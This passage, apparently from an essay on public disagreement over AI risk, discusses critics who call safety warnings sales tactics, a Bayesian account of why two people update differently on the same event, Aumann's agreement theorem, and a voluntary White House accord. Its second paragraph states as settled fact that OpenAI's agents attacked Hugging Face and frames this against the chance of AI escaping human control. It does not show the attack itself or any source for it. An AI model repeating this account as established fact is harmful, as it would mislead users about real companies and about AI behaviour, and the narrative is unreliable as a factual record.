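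Others denied that it was much of a warning. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had said shortly before the essay that AI companies stressed security because they planned to sell security products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the companies that wanted to coordinate a cartel. A post on Tech Trenches said, "I have heard this song since 2019." Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, thought the calls had more to do with the expense of the race, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China dismissed them as a "Cold War tactic".

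Nobody in this argument disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was close to common knowledge, yet people drew opposite conclusions from it. Two people might both think there is a 5% chance that AI will escape human control. One thinks the attack was ten times as likely if AI will escape control as if it won't. The other blames a badly designed test and thinks the attack was only 1.2 times as likely. The first should now put the chance at 34% and the second at 6%. Their estimates can stay that far apart even if each knows exactly what the other knows about the attack, and knows that the other knows it.

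In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same beliefs can't go on disagreeing about a probability once their estimates of it are common knowledge. The theorem doesn't apply here because people start from different beliefs about AI, and the critics do not accept the executives' statements as honest estimates. If Huang thinks that a warning is a sales pitch, hearing it repeatedly in public won't tell him what the speaker believes. A building's smoke alarm avoids this problem because nobody suspects a financial motive behind it.

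Agreement on the danger would not have settled what to do either. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how advanced AI might develop, takes the danger more seriously than Dario Amodei does. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China would last, so the United States should pause as soon as possible and negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Yudkowsky had predicted this sort of disagreement.

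However, people who disagreed about the danger did agree on some precautions. On 29 September, about two weeks after mocking the case for slowing down, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump could sign it without sharing Amodei's estimate of p, because it committed its signatories to little and did not limit the pace of development.
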